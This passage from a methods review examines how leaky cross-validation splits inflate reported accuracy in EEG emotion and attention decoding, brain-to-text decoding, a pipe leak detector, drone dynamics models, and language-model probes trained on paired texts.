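All three encoders learn by contrastive training on matching pairs. *Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Based on Temporal Asynchronous Alignment Contrastive Learning* (2026), which uses the same pairing, describes the procedure: pick two people at random, take the same stretch of the same clip from both, and train the encoder to give the two segments similar representations. The aim is to remove differences between people. But what the two segments have in common is the clip, so the training also rewards features that identify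 it. (Xu and Plataniotis did not test encoders trained without this pairing, so they can't say whether it causes the problem.)

They first froze each encoder and trained a logistic regression probe to identify the clip from the encoder's output. They trained the probe on data from some people and tested it on data from others. FACED-9 includes all nine emotional states, while FACED-2 leaves out the four neutral clips and keeps only the positive and negative ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

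| Dataset | Chance | Ceiling from emotion alone | CLISA | MSHCL | DAEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACED-2 | 4.17 | 8.33 | 38.14 | 26.97 | 58.54 |
| FACED-9 | 3.57 | 33.33 | 36.35 | 25.46 | 55.30 |
| SEED | 6.67 | 20.00 | 40.32 | – | 43.89 |

The probes did six to fifteen times better than chance at identifying clips. But an encoder that captured only emotion would also beat chance, because emotion narrows down the possible clips. FACED-2 has twelve positive and twelve negative clips, so a probe that identified the emotion perfectly and then guessed among the clips with that emotion would be right one time in twelve, or 8.33%. Every probe on FACED-2 and SEED was at least twice as accurate as emotion alone would allow.

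On FACED-9, where most emotions have only three clips, the probe identified the clip from MSHCL 25.46% of the time. This is below the ceiling, but the ceiling assumes that the emotion is always identified correctly, and MSHCL's classifier did so only 47.20% of the time. At that accuracy, guessing among the three clips for the predicted emotion would be right about 16% of the time (0.472/3). The probe's higher accuracy suggests that MSHCL also carries some information about the individual clip.

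The second test used the pseudocategories that Kilgallen and colleagues devised for photographs, which are meaningless classes that each contain one item from every real class. Xu and Plataniotis extended the test to new people. They held out people and clips together in each fold, trained a classifier on the pseudocategories, and tested it on the new people, once with clips used in training and once with new clips. Accuracy was higher on the clips used in training, by 5.97 to 24.52 percentage points on FACED and by 38.84 and 46.63 points on SEED.

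Xu and Plataniotis report only these gaps, and a gap can also arise when badly chosen pseudocategories push accuracy on new clips below chance. But accuracy can't be negative, so accuracy on familiar clips must be at least as large as the gap. It was therefore at least 38.84% on SEED, where chance is 20%, and at least 18.99% on FACED-2, where chance is 8.33%. On FACED-9, chance is 33.33% and the largest gap is 21.63 points, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the classifiers recognised the clips. Xu and Plataniotis rely on the gap for this dataset, but the probe is better evidence.

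### Why the baseline has to be matched

A representation can contain the clip's identity without the emotion classifier using it. To measure the effect on accuracy, Xu and Plataniotis retrained each system's classifier under a joint hold-out and compared its score with a matched baseline's.

Subtracting the joint score from the ordinary leave-people-out score would be simpler, but it would count any loss from having less training data as leakage. In the SEED example, the ordinary design trains on 210 recordings of 15 clips, and the joint hold-out trains on 168 recordings of 12 clips. A classifier that learns each emotion from four clips instead of five may do worse even if it never uses a clip's identity.

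The matched baseline removes this difference, because it also trains on region A but tests the held-out people on region C. The design is close to paired folds, except that Xu and Plataniotis chose the best training epoch separately for each test set.

Bendrich and colleagues used AMIGOS, a dataset in which people watched four long film excerpts, and measured performance with the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For valence (how pleasant the emotion is), their best F1-score fell from 0.741 with people held out to 0.639 with people and films held out. For arousal (how intense it is), it fell only from 0.699 to 0.686. But the training sets were unmatched. Holding out only people left 36 people and four films for training, while holding out films too left 33 people and three films, which is 31% fewer recordings. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of the drop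 in the valence score comes from the unfamiliar film and how much from the smaller training set.

AMIGOS also shows that a video can help predict the label without determining it. Three raters judged each viewer's face every twenty seconds, so the label can change during a film. Yet 97% of the samples from *The Dark Knight* were low in valence, and about 79% of those from *Mr. Bean* were high. Xu and Plataniotis recommend AMIGOS as a dataset on which the video doesn't determine the label, but a model that recognised the film would still have an advantage.

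### Correcting the loss with permuted labels

All three systems save the training epoch that scores best on the held-out fold. Xu and Plataniotis kept this practice because they wanted to test the systems as released, but it raises scores even when there is nothing to learn. To measure the effect, they permuted the training labels in blocks, each containing one person's response to one clip. Different people watching the same clip then get unrelated labels, which destroys the link between clip and emotion but leaves the folds and the class balance intact. (The child-by-child shuffle in the autism study, by contrast, was meant to preserve the shortcut.)

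For DAEST on FACED-2, in balanced accuracy, the calculation is

loss with real labels = 81.76 − 61.01 = 20.75

loss with permuted labels = 54.73 − 60.10 = −5.37

corrected loss = 20.75 − (−5.37) = 26.12

With meaningless labels, both scores should be 50. They are higher because accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch and the software keeps the one with the highest accuracy. The joint test set is smaller, so its accuracy fluctuates more and picking the best epoch raises it further, to 60.10 compared with 54.73 for the matched baseline. Without the correction, this larger increase would hide part of the loss in accuracy.

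The same numbers are more revealing if we first subtract each permuted score from the corresponding real one. This shows how many points each system gained from having real labels on FACED-2:

| System | Gain on familiar clips | Gain on new clips | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 16.39 | −1.50 | 17.90 |
| MSHCL | 20.99 | 15.65 | 5.35 |
| DAEST | 27.03 | 0.91 | 26.12 |

(The published losses differ from the subtraction by up to 0.01 because of rounding.) DAEST is the most accurate system on familiar clips, but on new clips it does hardly better than with meaningless labels, and CLISA does slightly worse. Only MSHCL keeps most of its gain. Removing the confound barely changed the ranking of the decoders in the photograph study, but here it moves MSHCL from second place to well ahead of the other two.

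The correction assumes that choosing the best epoch adds the same number of points with real labels as with permuted ones. This is doubtful, because any gain with permuted labels is luck, while some epochs may be genuinely better than others when the labels are real.

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the gain is luck. They saved a model after each of 80 epochs, chose the best on one set of trials (the selection trials) and scored it on another (the test trials). When all the trials came from one recording session of SEED, choosing among 80 epochs instead of five raised a graph network's score by 6.24 points on the selection trials but lowered it by 1.24 points on the test trials. When they trained on one session and tested on another, the score rose by 8.06 points on the selection trials and 4.47 points on the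 test trials. For a simpler network tested within one session, the rise on the selection trials was only 1.96 points. The models had already trained on data from the same people, so these figures can't be applied directly to Xu and Plataniotis's results, but they show that the gain varies with the model and the setting.

DAEST's loss on FACED-2 is large with or without the correction. It is 26.12 points with the correction, and would be 20.75 if choosing the epoch had helped both scores equally. Whether it helped both equally matters more for MSHCL, because the correction accounts for over half of its corrected loss of 5.35 points.

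A better solution is to choose the epoch on separate validation data, so that the test score needs no correction for luck. *A Unified Framework for EEG-Video Emotion Recognition* (2026) did this in one of its datasets, with eight people for validation. All its models scored lower, and the differences in accuracy between the proposed model and its competitors were not statistically significant. Its other dataset had 37 people, and only four could be moved from training to validation, too few for a stable choice of epoch.

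### How much accuracy depends on familiar videos

The corrected loss was positive for all eight combinations of system and dataset that Xu and Plataniotis report. It ranged from 2.17 points for MSHCL to 44.43 for DAEST, both on FACED-9. On SEED it was about 12 points for both CLISA and DAEST. (They left out MSHCL on SEED because their reproduction reached only 48.19%, compared with a published 89.3%.)

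They call these losses lower bounds because they retrained only the classifier. The encoders stayed frozen and had already been trained on every clip, including those held out from the classifier. An encoder trained without the held-out clips might represent them less well, which would lower the joint score and increase the loss.

This is plausible but not certain, because contrastive training usually pushes non-matching pairs apart as well as pulling matching pairs together. Two clips with the same emotion can be a non-matching pair here, so training on a held-out clip may have moved its representation away from the clips that would help the classifier label it. An encoder trained without the clip could then do better. Retraining the encoders for each block of held-out clips would settle the question, but it would take much more computation.

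Some of the 44.43 points may come from class imbalance rather than memorisation. On FACED-9, each joint test fold contained only three of the nine emotions, and only those three had lost clips from training. Most emotions have three clips, so losing even one removes a third of the emotion's examples and makes the classifier less likely to predict it. Xu and Plataniotis averaged accuracy over all nine emotions in both conditions, and their permuted runs had the same imbalance. As with leave-one-out scores, though, subtracting the permuted result may not cancel the effect exactly. FACED-2 gives a cleaner estimate because its two classes stay balanced.

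### The same story in different brains

Brain-to-text decoding tries to reconstruct the words that someone is hearing or reading. Its datasets have the same grid of people and stimuli, because many people hear the same stories. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) distinguishes two leaks. Brain signal leakage means that the training data include recordings from a test person, and text stimuli leakage means that they include a test passage.

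They found that earlier work split the data in five ways, each with at least one of these leaks. They replace these with a joint hold-out adapted to datasets in which not everyone hears everything. For each passage, it first picks one person's response. It then divides these responses by person, so that each passage goes to the same side of the split as the person chosen for it. Finally, it adds back every other response whose person and passage are on the same side, and discards the rest. For functional MRI, it assigns whole stories instead of passages, because each example spans several consecutive scans and so overlaps with its neighbours.

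Yin and colleagues tested a decoder called UniCoRN on functional MRI recordings of people listening to stories. The table gives BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the correct text. The extra test set shares no people or text with the training set, and the last column gives the decoder's scores on randomly shuffled brain signals.

| Split | What leaks | Usual test set | Extra test set | Shuffled signals |
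|---|---|---|---|---|
| By person | text | 49.56 | 18.43 | 47.39 |
| By story | people | 26.37 | 23.31 | 20.18 |
| Random | both | 50.24 | 16.96 | 48.48 |
| Random within each story | both | 49.63 | 17.20 | 50.21 |
| Continuous stretches of each story | people, a little text | 28.94 | 21.79 | 24.84 |
| Replacement | neither | 22.83 | 21.64 | 18.21 |

Splitting by person, the obvious choice for a decoder meant for new people, was almost as misleading as splitting at random. The decoder scored 49.56 on new people and 47.39 with scrambled input, so it was mostly reproducing text from its training set. With the replacement split, scrambling the input lowered the score from 22.83 to 18.21, so the brain signals contributed less than five points.

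The drop from 49.56 to 18.43 is a better estimate of the leak than the difference between 49.56 and 22.83, because it compares one decoder on two test sets, though the texts may differ in difficulty. The difference between 49.56 and 22.83 also reflects the two decoders' different training data, a problem that the matched baseline avoids. The results for EEG recorded during reading were similar. Under the split by person, UniCoRN's score fell from 58.09 to 18.54 on the extra test set, and the score of another decoder, EEG2Text, fell from 51.22 to 17.41. Under the replacement split, neither score fell by more than one point.

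Even these lower scores overstate how well the decoders work, because in the main tests the decoder received the correct preceding words each time it predicted the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. Without it, UniCoRN's score under the replacement split fell from 22.83 to 16.85 on functional MRI, and EEG2Text's fell from 24.49 to 13.52 on EEG. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) attributes part of the dispute over such decoders to unstable EEG signals in existing benchmarks, and reports evidence from a new dataset that decoding without teacher forcing is feasible.

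### What a joint hold-out costs

If everyone sees everything, and a fold holds out a fraction p of the people and v of the videos, then

training share = (1 − p)(1 − v)

test share = pv

discarded share = p + v − 2pv

Holding out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the videos leaves 64% of the recordings for training and 4% for testing, and discards the other 32%. Holding out a fifth of the people but no videos would leave 80% for training and 20% for testing. Bendrich and colleagues had recordings of 34 people watching four films, and held out one person and one film at a time. Of the 136 recordings, each model trained on 99 and was tested on one, and 36 went unused.

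A validation set leaves more recordings unused, because it needs its own people and videos. If training gets 60% of the people and 60% of the videos, and validation and testing get 20% of each, only 36% of the recordings can be used for training, and 56% go unused in each fold.

Discarding this much data may weaken the model. In the functional MRI experiment, the decoder trained on the split by story scored 23.31 on the extra test set, slightly higher than the decoder trained on the replacement split, which scored 21.64. The split by story lets people appear on both sides but discards no data, which could explain the difference. A deployed decoder can be trained on all the data, so a joint hold-out may somewhat underestimate its performance.

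Yin and colleagues argue that losing some recordings is unavoidable in existing datasets. A split can keep every recording only if the participants fall into two sets with no story in common, but in most experiments shared stories connect all the participants. They recommend that future studies recruit separate people for validation and testing and give them stories that nobody in the training set has heard.

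## Windows cut from one recording: attention decoding, pipelines and drone flight

Many datasets consist of a few long recordings. To get enough training examples, researchers cut each recording into windows, typically a few seconds long, and give every window the recording's label. The windows from one recording form a group, just as one person's records do. They also have an order in time, and windows close together usually resemble each other more than windows far apart.

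*The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why EEG drifts during a session. Sensors shift, nervous participants relax, tired ones become drowsy, and people with strained eyes start to squint, which adds muscle activity to the signal. Together, these slow changes can make a particular stretch of a recording identifiable. Pipe and drone recordings also have identifying features. The flow speed in a test pipe stays constant throughout a recording, and neighbouring moments of a drone flight share a battery level and a planned route.

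How much this helps a classifier depends on the order of the experimental conditions. If the label stays the same for minutes, the classifier can predict it just by recognising the stretch of recording. Drift affects all the conditions about equally when they alternate every few seconds, so the inflation can be small. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, decoded which of five phrases people were imagining. Accuracy was 32.7% with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 31.5% on an unseen continuous block of trials, where chance was 20%.

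### Blocks, conditions and gaps

Block-wise folds keep each continuous stretch of recording, such as a trial or a run of one task, entirely in training or entirely in test. Leave-one-condition-out folds hold out everything recorded under one condition. The listening experiment in *Linear stimulus reconstruction works on the KU Leuven audiovisual, gaze-controlled auditory attention* (2024) had two ten-minute trials in each of four conditions. A model tested on one trial can still train on the other trial from that condition unless the whole condition is held out.

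If the boundary between training and test data falls inside a recording, the windows on either side may overlap. For example, 61 pressure readings give 52 windows of ten readings when each window starts one reading after the previous one, and neighbouring windows share nine readings. If the first 42 windows are used for training and the last ten for testing, nine of the ten test windows contain at least one reading from the training set. Splitting the readings before cutting the windows removes the overlap, but an 80/20 split then leaves only three test windows.

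If windows are w samples long and start every s samples, a researcher has to drop w/s − 1 (rounded up) windows at the boundary. A model that also uses samples from outside its window needs a longer gap. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) leaves a gap of one context margin on each side when taking validation data from the end of a training recording.

A gap removes shared samples and any similarity that fades quickly, but not what stays constant throughout the recording. Suppose the correlation between two windows t seconds apart is

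correlation = c + (1 − c) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ measures how quickly the fading part disappears. A gap several times as long as τ leaves a correlation of about c, however much longer we make it. If the model will predict later parts of recordings it has already seen, c will also be there in use, and a gap is enough. A claim about new recordings requires holding out whole recordings. No gap is then needed, unless one recording follows another so closely that the drift carries over.

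### Recognising the trial and recognising the story

Auditory attention decoding uses EEG to work out which of several speakers a listener is following. The eventual aim is to build hearing aids that amplify that speaker's voice. Some decoders reconstruct the envelope of the speech (its changing loudness) from the EEG and choose the speaker whose envelope matches best. Others, called side classifiers, use the EEG alone to predict whether the listener is attending to the left or the right.

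In most experiments the listener follows the same speaker for a whole trial, and the same stories recur in other trials or for other listeners. If windows from one trial are in both the training and test sets, a decoder can recognise the trial and copy its label. Holding out whole trials prevents this leak, but the decoder may still have trained on another trial that used the same story. *Scattering Transform for Auditory Attention Decoding* (2026) distinguishes splits by random window, by trial, by speaker, by listener, and by listener and speaker jointly.

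Alavi and Williamson measured the first leak by comparing random folds of overlapping windows with folds that held out whole trials. They measured the second by comparing whole-trial folds with content-disjoint folds, in which no test story occurs in training. They identified repeated stories by correlating the envelopes, because the datasets' labels were unreliable. The 320 trials in the KU Leuven dataset contained only four groups of stories. The table shows percentage accuracy on that dataset for five-second windows, where chance is 50%.

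| Leak tested | Decoder | With the leak | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trial | earlier flow decoder | 86.4 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| Same trial | earlier envelope decoder | 76.1 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Same story | linear | 66.2 | 64.9 | 1.2 |
| Same story | VLAAI, a deep network | 63.5 | 63.8 | −0.2 |
| Same story | dilated convolutional network | 66.5 | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| Same story | CoupleFlow | 74.8 | 72.8 | 2.0 |

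(Some differences don't match the rounded scores exactly.) On a Danish dataset, recognising the trial raised the two earlier decoders' scores by 27.4 and 16.7 points, while sharing stories between training and test data changed the other four decoders' scores by at most 0.3 points. Even CoupleFlow's two-point difference may not be due to leakage, because its whole-trial folds included all four groups of stories in training and its content-disjoint folds only three. Nobody tested the same decoder under all three designs, so the table can't show how much the earlier decoders' scores would have dropped with new stories.

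A dataset from Nanjing University gives the clearest evidence of trial recognition. Alavi and Williamson found that its EEG does not line up with its audio at any time offset, so a decoder can't use the brain's moment-by-moment response to the speech. The flow decoder still scored 86.0% when trials were split across folds, but only 54.5% when each trial stayed in one fold.

Window length offers another way to detect this leak. A decoder that follows the brain's response to speech should improve as it gets more of it. Alavi and Williamson derive an approximate law,

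accuracy = Φ(κ√T)

where T is the window length in seconds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ is a constant for each dataset and decoder. CoupleFlow scored 60.5% on one-second windows from KU Leuven, which implies a κ of 0.27 and an accuracy of about 72% at five seconds. The actual figure was 72.7%. A side classifier called DARNet scored 85.4% at one second on a Mandarin dataset, with the last tenth of every trial as its test set. By the same law it should have reached 99% at five seconds, but it scored 86.0%. A classifier that recognises the trial gains little from a longer window, because a second of EEG is already enough to identify the trial. On content-disjoint folds, its accuracy was 56.0% at one second and 59.4% at five.

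Grouping can also leave too few trials for a fair test. In a 255-electrode dataset, the accuracy of three side classifiers fell from about 99% to between 40% and 47%, below chance. Each listener had only four trials, so a content-disjoint training set had one trial per side. The classifiers may have learned some other difference between those two trials, such as which came first. If the order was reversed in the test trials, accuracy would fall below chance, as it did in the counterbalanced experiments that Görgen and colleagues described. In the KU Leuven dataset, each listener's test fold contained only one side, so Alavi and Williamson consider the side task ill-posed there.

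They conclude that the inflated scores come from windows of familiar trials and not from familiar stories. That fits the decoders they tested, but a familiar story could matter more if listeners always follow it or always ignore it. A network that recognises such a story from its trace in the EEG also knows whether it is the one to reconstruct. If listeners follow the story in half its trials and ignore it in the other half, recognising it is no help. A balance index measures the risk:

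balance index = average over stories of |times followed − times ignored| / (times followed + times ignored)

It is 0 when every story has both roles equally often, and 1 when every story has only one.

Leave-one-paired-envelope-out cross-validation is a proposed remedy for unbalanced datasets. For each test trial, it removes from training every trial that plays the same two stories, whichever one the listener followed. This is stricter than holding out one trial, but it keeps both test stories out of training only if each story is always paired with the same other story. If one trial plays stories A and B and another plays B and C, holding out the pair A–B leaves B in the training set. Content-disjoint folds put both trials in one group because they share a story.

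Holding out whole types of pairing changes accuracy little when a decoder doesn't rely on familiar pairings. In *A High-Density EEG Dataset for Stimulus-Driven Auditory Attention* (2026), people reported which of two competing sounds had drawn their attention. Decoding accuracy was 68.4% with random trials held out and 68.3% with whole types of pairing held out. The held-out pairings still used categories of sound from the training data, so the second figure applies only to new combinations of those categories.

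### Workload classifiers that change places

Researchers often use cross-validation to choose between classifiers, and a leak can favour the wrong one. Schroeder and colleagues tested this on three EEG datasets with 74 participants in total. Participants did the n-back task, watching a series of numbers or letters and responding when the current one matched the one n steps earlier. A larger n raises mental workload, and the classifiers had to tell two workload levels apart. The researchers cut the EEG into two-second windows without overlap, so samples shared between windows can't explain the results.

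They arranged each person's data into three sets, each containing every workload level, and compared four designs. The strictest trained on the first set and tested on the other two. The second held out one set at a time. The last two used ten folds and ignored the boundaries between sets. One of these cut the data into consecutive segments, and the other shuffled the windows first. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

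| Classifier | Train on first set | Hold out one set | Ten ordered folds | Ten shuffled folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband Riemannian | 59.4 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Narrowband Riemannian | 65.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Band power | 62.5 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Filter bank | 65.9 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 85.2 |

The Riemannian classifiers compare the covariance between electrodes with its average for each workload level, and fit little else. The filter bank classifier learns combinations of electrodes in many frequency bands, which gives it more ways to fit one stretch of a recording. Its lead over the narrowband Riemannian classifier was 0.2 points in the strictest design and 10.6 with shuffled folds. When the two workload levels were similar, the narrowband classifier was significantly better than all the others in the strictest design, but significantly worse than the filter bank in both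 ten-fold designs.

Not all of the filter bank's 19.3-point gain is leakage. The strictest design trains on a third of the data, whereas the ten-fold designs train on nine-tenths. Part of the 12-point rise from holding out one set to ordered folds could also come from extra training data, although the same change raised the broadband classifier's accuracy by only 3.3 points. Shuffling is a cleaner comparison because both ten-fold designs train on the same amount of data, and it added 3.4 points to the filter bank's score. (The figure of 30.4 points in the abstract is the upper end of a 95% interval, not an average difference.)

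Schroeder and colleagues describe a more direct test by White and Power, who randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks in an emotion dataset. Reassigning the labels did not lower accuracy when the folds ignored blocks, so the classifiers must have been recognising blocks instead of emotions. White and Power also argued that block-wise folds can underestimate accuracy, because a classifier may overfit to the blocks in its training set.

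Some experiments confound time with condition so thoroughly that no choice of folds can separate them. In one of the three datasets, participants did all the runs of one workload level consecutively on each recording day. With data from a single day, accuracy averaged 10.1 points higher than when each of three days served as a set, and the rise also appeared in the two stricter designs. Adeika and Osuagwu had a similar problem when they compared imagined speech with rest. They kept each trial in one fold, but rest came first in every trial. Accuracy was 64.8% when the two windows were five seconds apart and 61.0% when they were two seconds apart, so elapsed time probably accounted for some of the accuracy. Varying the order of conditions during the experiment would avoid the problem.

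### Taking apart a near-perfect leak detector

A fall in accuracy after a change of folds may have several causes. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection …*, separated two of these causes for a leak detector with a reported accuracy of 100%. The detector uses two pressure sensors on a six-metre pipe carrying air and water, and classifies the pipe as having no leak, one leak or two.

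The experiment covered 15 flow conditions, combining three gas speeds with five liquid speeds. Each sensor made one 30-second recording for each condition and leak state, or 45 recordings per sensor. The sensors took two readings a second, so each recording has 61 readings, the number used in the overlap example above.

The original study trained on the first 80% of the data in time and tested on the rest, with every flow condition on both sides. It also gave the detector the gas and liquid speeds as inputs. Suleiman and colleagues ran all four combinations of split and inputs, training each ten times with different random seeds. These are the accuracies for windows of ten readings, in per cent:

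| Split | Flow speeds included | Flow speeds withheld |
|---|---|---|
| By time, every condition in training | A: 93.3 | D: 88.4 |
| Leave one condition out | B: 62.6 | C: 59.1 |

They define the two components and their interaction as

split component = A − B = 30.7

input component = B − C = 3.5

interaction = A − B − D + C = 1.4

The split accounts for about 90% of the 34.2-point fall from A to C. Knowing the flow speeds added 4.9 points under the time-based split (A − D) and 3.5 points when the condition was new (B − C). The difference between these gains is the interaction, which shows whether the effect of one change depends on the other. The interaction was −2.2 points for windows of six readings and −2.7 for windows of eight. Suleiman and colleagues call the two components approximately additive, which is fair because the split component was at least 27 points at every window length.

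They also say the interaction is within the variation between seeds, but the average over ten seeds is more precise than a single run. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 0.4 to 0.6 points, so the interaction is probably real, though small and inconsistent in direction. Calculating it required cell D. Without that cell, the sizes of the components would also have depended on which change came first.

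Training-set size can't explain the split component, because leaving out one condition trains on 14/15 of the windows, more than the 80% in the time-based split. But the component combines the effects of testing on a new recording and testing on a new condition. Each combination of condition and leak state has only one recording, so a detector that recognises the recording can identify the leak state from that alone. The 93.3% therefore applies to the last few seconds of a familiar recording, not to a new recording at a familiar flow speed. Measuring accuracy on the latter would require repeated recordings of each condition.

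The breakdown also starts from 93.3% instead of the published 100%, so it doesn't explain the first 6.7 points. The original study used only the nine conditions with complete labels. Leaving out one of those nine at a time gave 50.9%.

False alarms and missed leaks also matter to an operator. With new conditions and no flow speeds, the detector raised an alarm on 34.1% of windows without a leak and missed 10.2% of windows with one. The nine classifiers' accuracies ranged from 39.4% to 61.6%, but their false-alarm rates varied more. A neural network had an accuracy of 58.4%, close to the main detector's 59.1%, but a false-alarm rate of only 16.4%.

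In two conditions, both at the highest liquid speed, accuracy was exactly one in three, the chance level, for every seed. Suleiman and colleagues do not settle whether the sensors or the variety of training conditions caused this. The two conditions lie at the edge of the tested range, so the detector has to extrapolate when they are held out. On a pipeline that always runs within that range, the detector would only need to interpolate, and the average over all 15 conditions may underestimate its accuracy.

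Suleiman and colleagues found an even larger drop in a public set of 684 acoustic recordings from a gas pipeline, where the task was to identify the gas pressure. Accuracy fell from 96.8% with a random split to 35.4% when they held out combinations of microphone and background noise. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four such combinations.

### Does a grouped score hold for new flights?

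Every comparison in this section divides existing recordings in a different way, so none can show whether a grouped score predicts performance on recordings made after the model was finished. The "fresh seeds" in the drone audit, *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, are new random starting points for training, and the audit involved no new flights. It measures how much a model's score improves when its training data include parts of the test flights.

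The audit used 106 recordings of a 27-gram drone and set aside 26 complete flights for testing. The model predicts the drone's next state from its current state and motor commands, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. One version was trained on 16,000 windows from the other flights. The contaminated version was trained on the same set, but with 4,000 of the windows replaced by windows from the test flights. Both versions used the same validation data and the same 1,300 test starting points, and each was trained with 20 seeds.

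Sharing flights reduced the position error after one second from 0.299 to 0.262 metres (12.1%), with a 95% interval for the change of −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres. The plan, fixed before these runs, required an improvement of at least 10% and an interval entirely below zero. The interval included zero, so the main result was negative. The intervals after half a second and after two seconds did exclude zero, which suggests that the leak is real but its size is uncertain.

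The effect is modest given how much of the test data the model had trained on. The audit excluded the exact starting points of the tests from the added windows, but half of those windows were within 0.26 seconds of one, and 90.5% fell inside a two-second stretch used for testing. In the attention experiments, a model could infer the label by recognising the trial, whereas here it has to predict motion, and much of what it needs to learn is the same in every flight.

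Differences between flights contributed 95.9% of the uncertainty in the average change, and differences between seeds only 1.1%. Training with more seeds would therefore hardly have narrowed the interval. The largest improvement, 0.376 metres, was on one flight with an unusual pattern of manoeuvres, while the 12 flights in a trefoil pattern showed almost no change on average.

It is unknown whether 0.299 metres is a good forecast for a new flight, because the 26 test flights came from the same collection as the training flights and often repeated their manoeuvres. Schroeder and colleagues cite work by Varoquaux and others in which leaving out one brain scan at a time overestimated accuracy by up to 43% compared with independent test sets, but that work checked an ungrouped score. The leukaemia study came closer to the check needed here, because it also tested its classifiers on a separate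 set of images from new people. They scored well below their grouped scores on those images, so a grouped score can still be far too high.

For the drone, a researcher could freeze the model and record its predicted error, then fly new routes on other days with other batteries and compare the measured error with the prediction.

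## Probes on language models: splitting contrast pairs

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a label from the activations of a frozen language model. To train one, researchers run the model on each text, save the numbers that one layer computes, and fit the probe to them. If the probe works on new texts, that layer contains information about the label that a simple rule can extract.

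The texts often come in pairs that differ mainly in one property. Preference datasets pair a reply that people chose with one they rejected. NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset, pairs a passage containing the correct answer with a copy that has a different name or date in its place, so the copy conflicts with what the model has memorised. Pairing stops a probe from relying on the topic, because every topic appears under both labels. But a pair is still a group, and its members have opposite labels, whereas one patient's recordings usually share a label. Splitting the rows at random can therefore make the score too high or too low.

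### Differences: the partner gives the answer away

Kirin (2026), in *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, asked whether a model's activations show which of two replies people prefer. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same layers up to four times on each token. The replies came from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. One probe read the difference between the activations for the two replies:

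d = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

If every row were +d, every label would be the same. Kirin therefore made two rows from each pair, +d labeled +1 and −d labeled −1, and then split the rows at random.

The probe multiplies a row x by its weights w, adds no intercept, and predicts the sign of the result. Suppose +d is in the training set and the probe has fitted it, so that w·d > 0. If −d is in the test set, its score is

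w·(−d) = −(w·d) < 0

which is correct. This works even if d is pure noise. If the probe gets +d wrong, it also gets −d wrong, so its accuracy on test rows with a partner in training is just its training accuracy on those partners. The second row isn't even new data. Logistic regression's loss depends on the label times the score, which is w·d for both rows. Splitting them at random is like photocopying every example and dealing out the copies.

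The original probe could easily memorise its training rows. Kirin fitted it to 1,000 examples, and the activations from the last loop have 2,048 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, described in the first section, a linear rule in that many dimensions can fit 1,000 points in general position whatever their labels.

The probe's accuracy was 84.5%. With whole pairs held out, it was 56.5%, according to an erratum that Kirin published in July 2026.

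The drop reflects the change in sample size as well as leakage. Kirin trained the corrected probe on 32,000 pairs instead of 1,000 examples. The extra data should have made the probe more accurate on new pairs, but 32,000 pairs are also far too many for a linear rule to memorise completely, so a random split of the larger dataset would probably have inflated the score less. The choice of loops probably matters little, since reading all four instead of just the last raised the leaky score only to 86.25%. The drop therefore reflects a leak in a small experiment and isn't a correction to apply to other probes.

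### Single replies: the partner gives the wrong answer

Kirin's second probe judged each reply on its own. Each pair again gave two rows, the chosen reply's activations with one label and the rejected reply's with the other. We can write them as

h(chosen) = g + v + noise

h(rejected) = g − v + noise

where g is what the two rows share, including the conversation before the reply, and v is the part that reflects preference.

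If both rows of a pair are in training, memorising g doesn't help the probe, because it shifts both scores in the same direction. If only the chosen reply is in training, the probe can fit it by giving g a positive score, but the rejected reply in the test set then also gets a positive score and is misclassified. With a random split, memorising g therefore helps in training only on the pairs where it causes test errors.

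In Kirin's data, 74% of test rows had their partner in the training set, and accuracy was 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With whole pairs held out, accuracy was 54.2%, slightly better than guessing.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the partners affected both probes. If the single-reply probe was right on 54.2% of the rows without a partner in training, those rows contributed 0.26 × 54.2 = 14.1 points to its accuracy. The other 7.7 points came from the rows with a partner, so the probe was right on only about 10% of them. If the same share of the difference probe's test rows had partners in training, the same calculation gives it an accuracy of about 94% on those rows.

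Because of these two errors, the difference probe seemed to work well and the single-reply probe seemed to do worse than chance, with a gap of 63 points between them. Kirin treated the below-chance score as the central finding and concluded that the model represents preference mainly as a relation between two replies. The erratum withdraws that interpretation, because single replies do carry some information about preference.

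It still makes the weaker claim that the difference probe is 2.3 points more accurate (95% interval 1.3 to 3.3). Even this comparison gives the difference probe an advantage, because it uses both replies at once. When Kirin used the single-reply scores to rank the two replies in each pair, accuracy rose to 55.5%. This cut the difference probe's lead to one point, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

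### A misleading choice of layer

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found the same inversion with NQ-Swap. Yen trained a probe on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish prompts with a conflict from prompts without one, using 852 activations. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 when rows were split at random and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept together.

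The size of the error probably varies between layers. When a layer's activations mostly reflect the shared wording, g dominates and the partner's label biases the probe toward the wrong answer, but v can outweigh g in layers that strongly encode the conflict. A row-level split can therefore distort comparisons between layers as well as individual scores.

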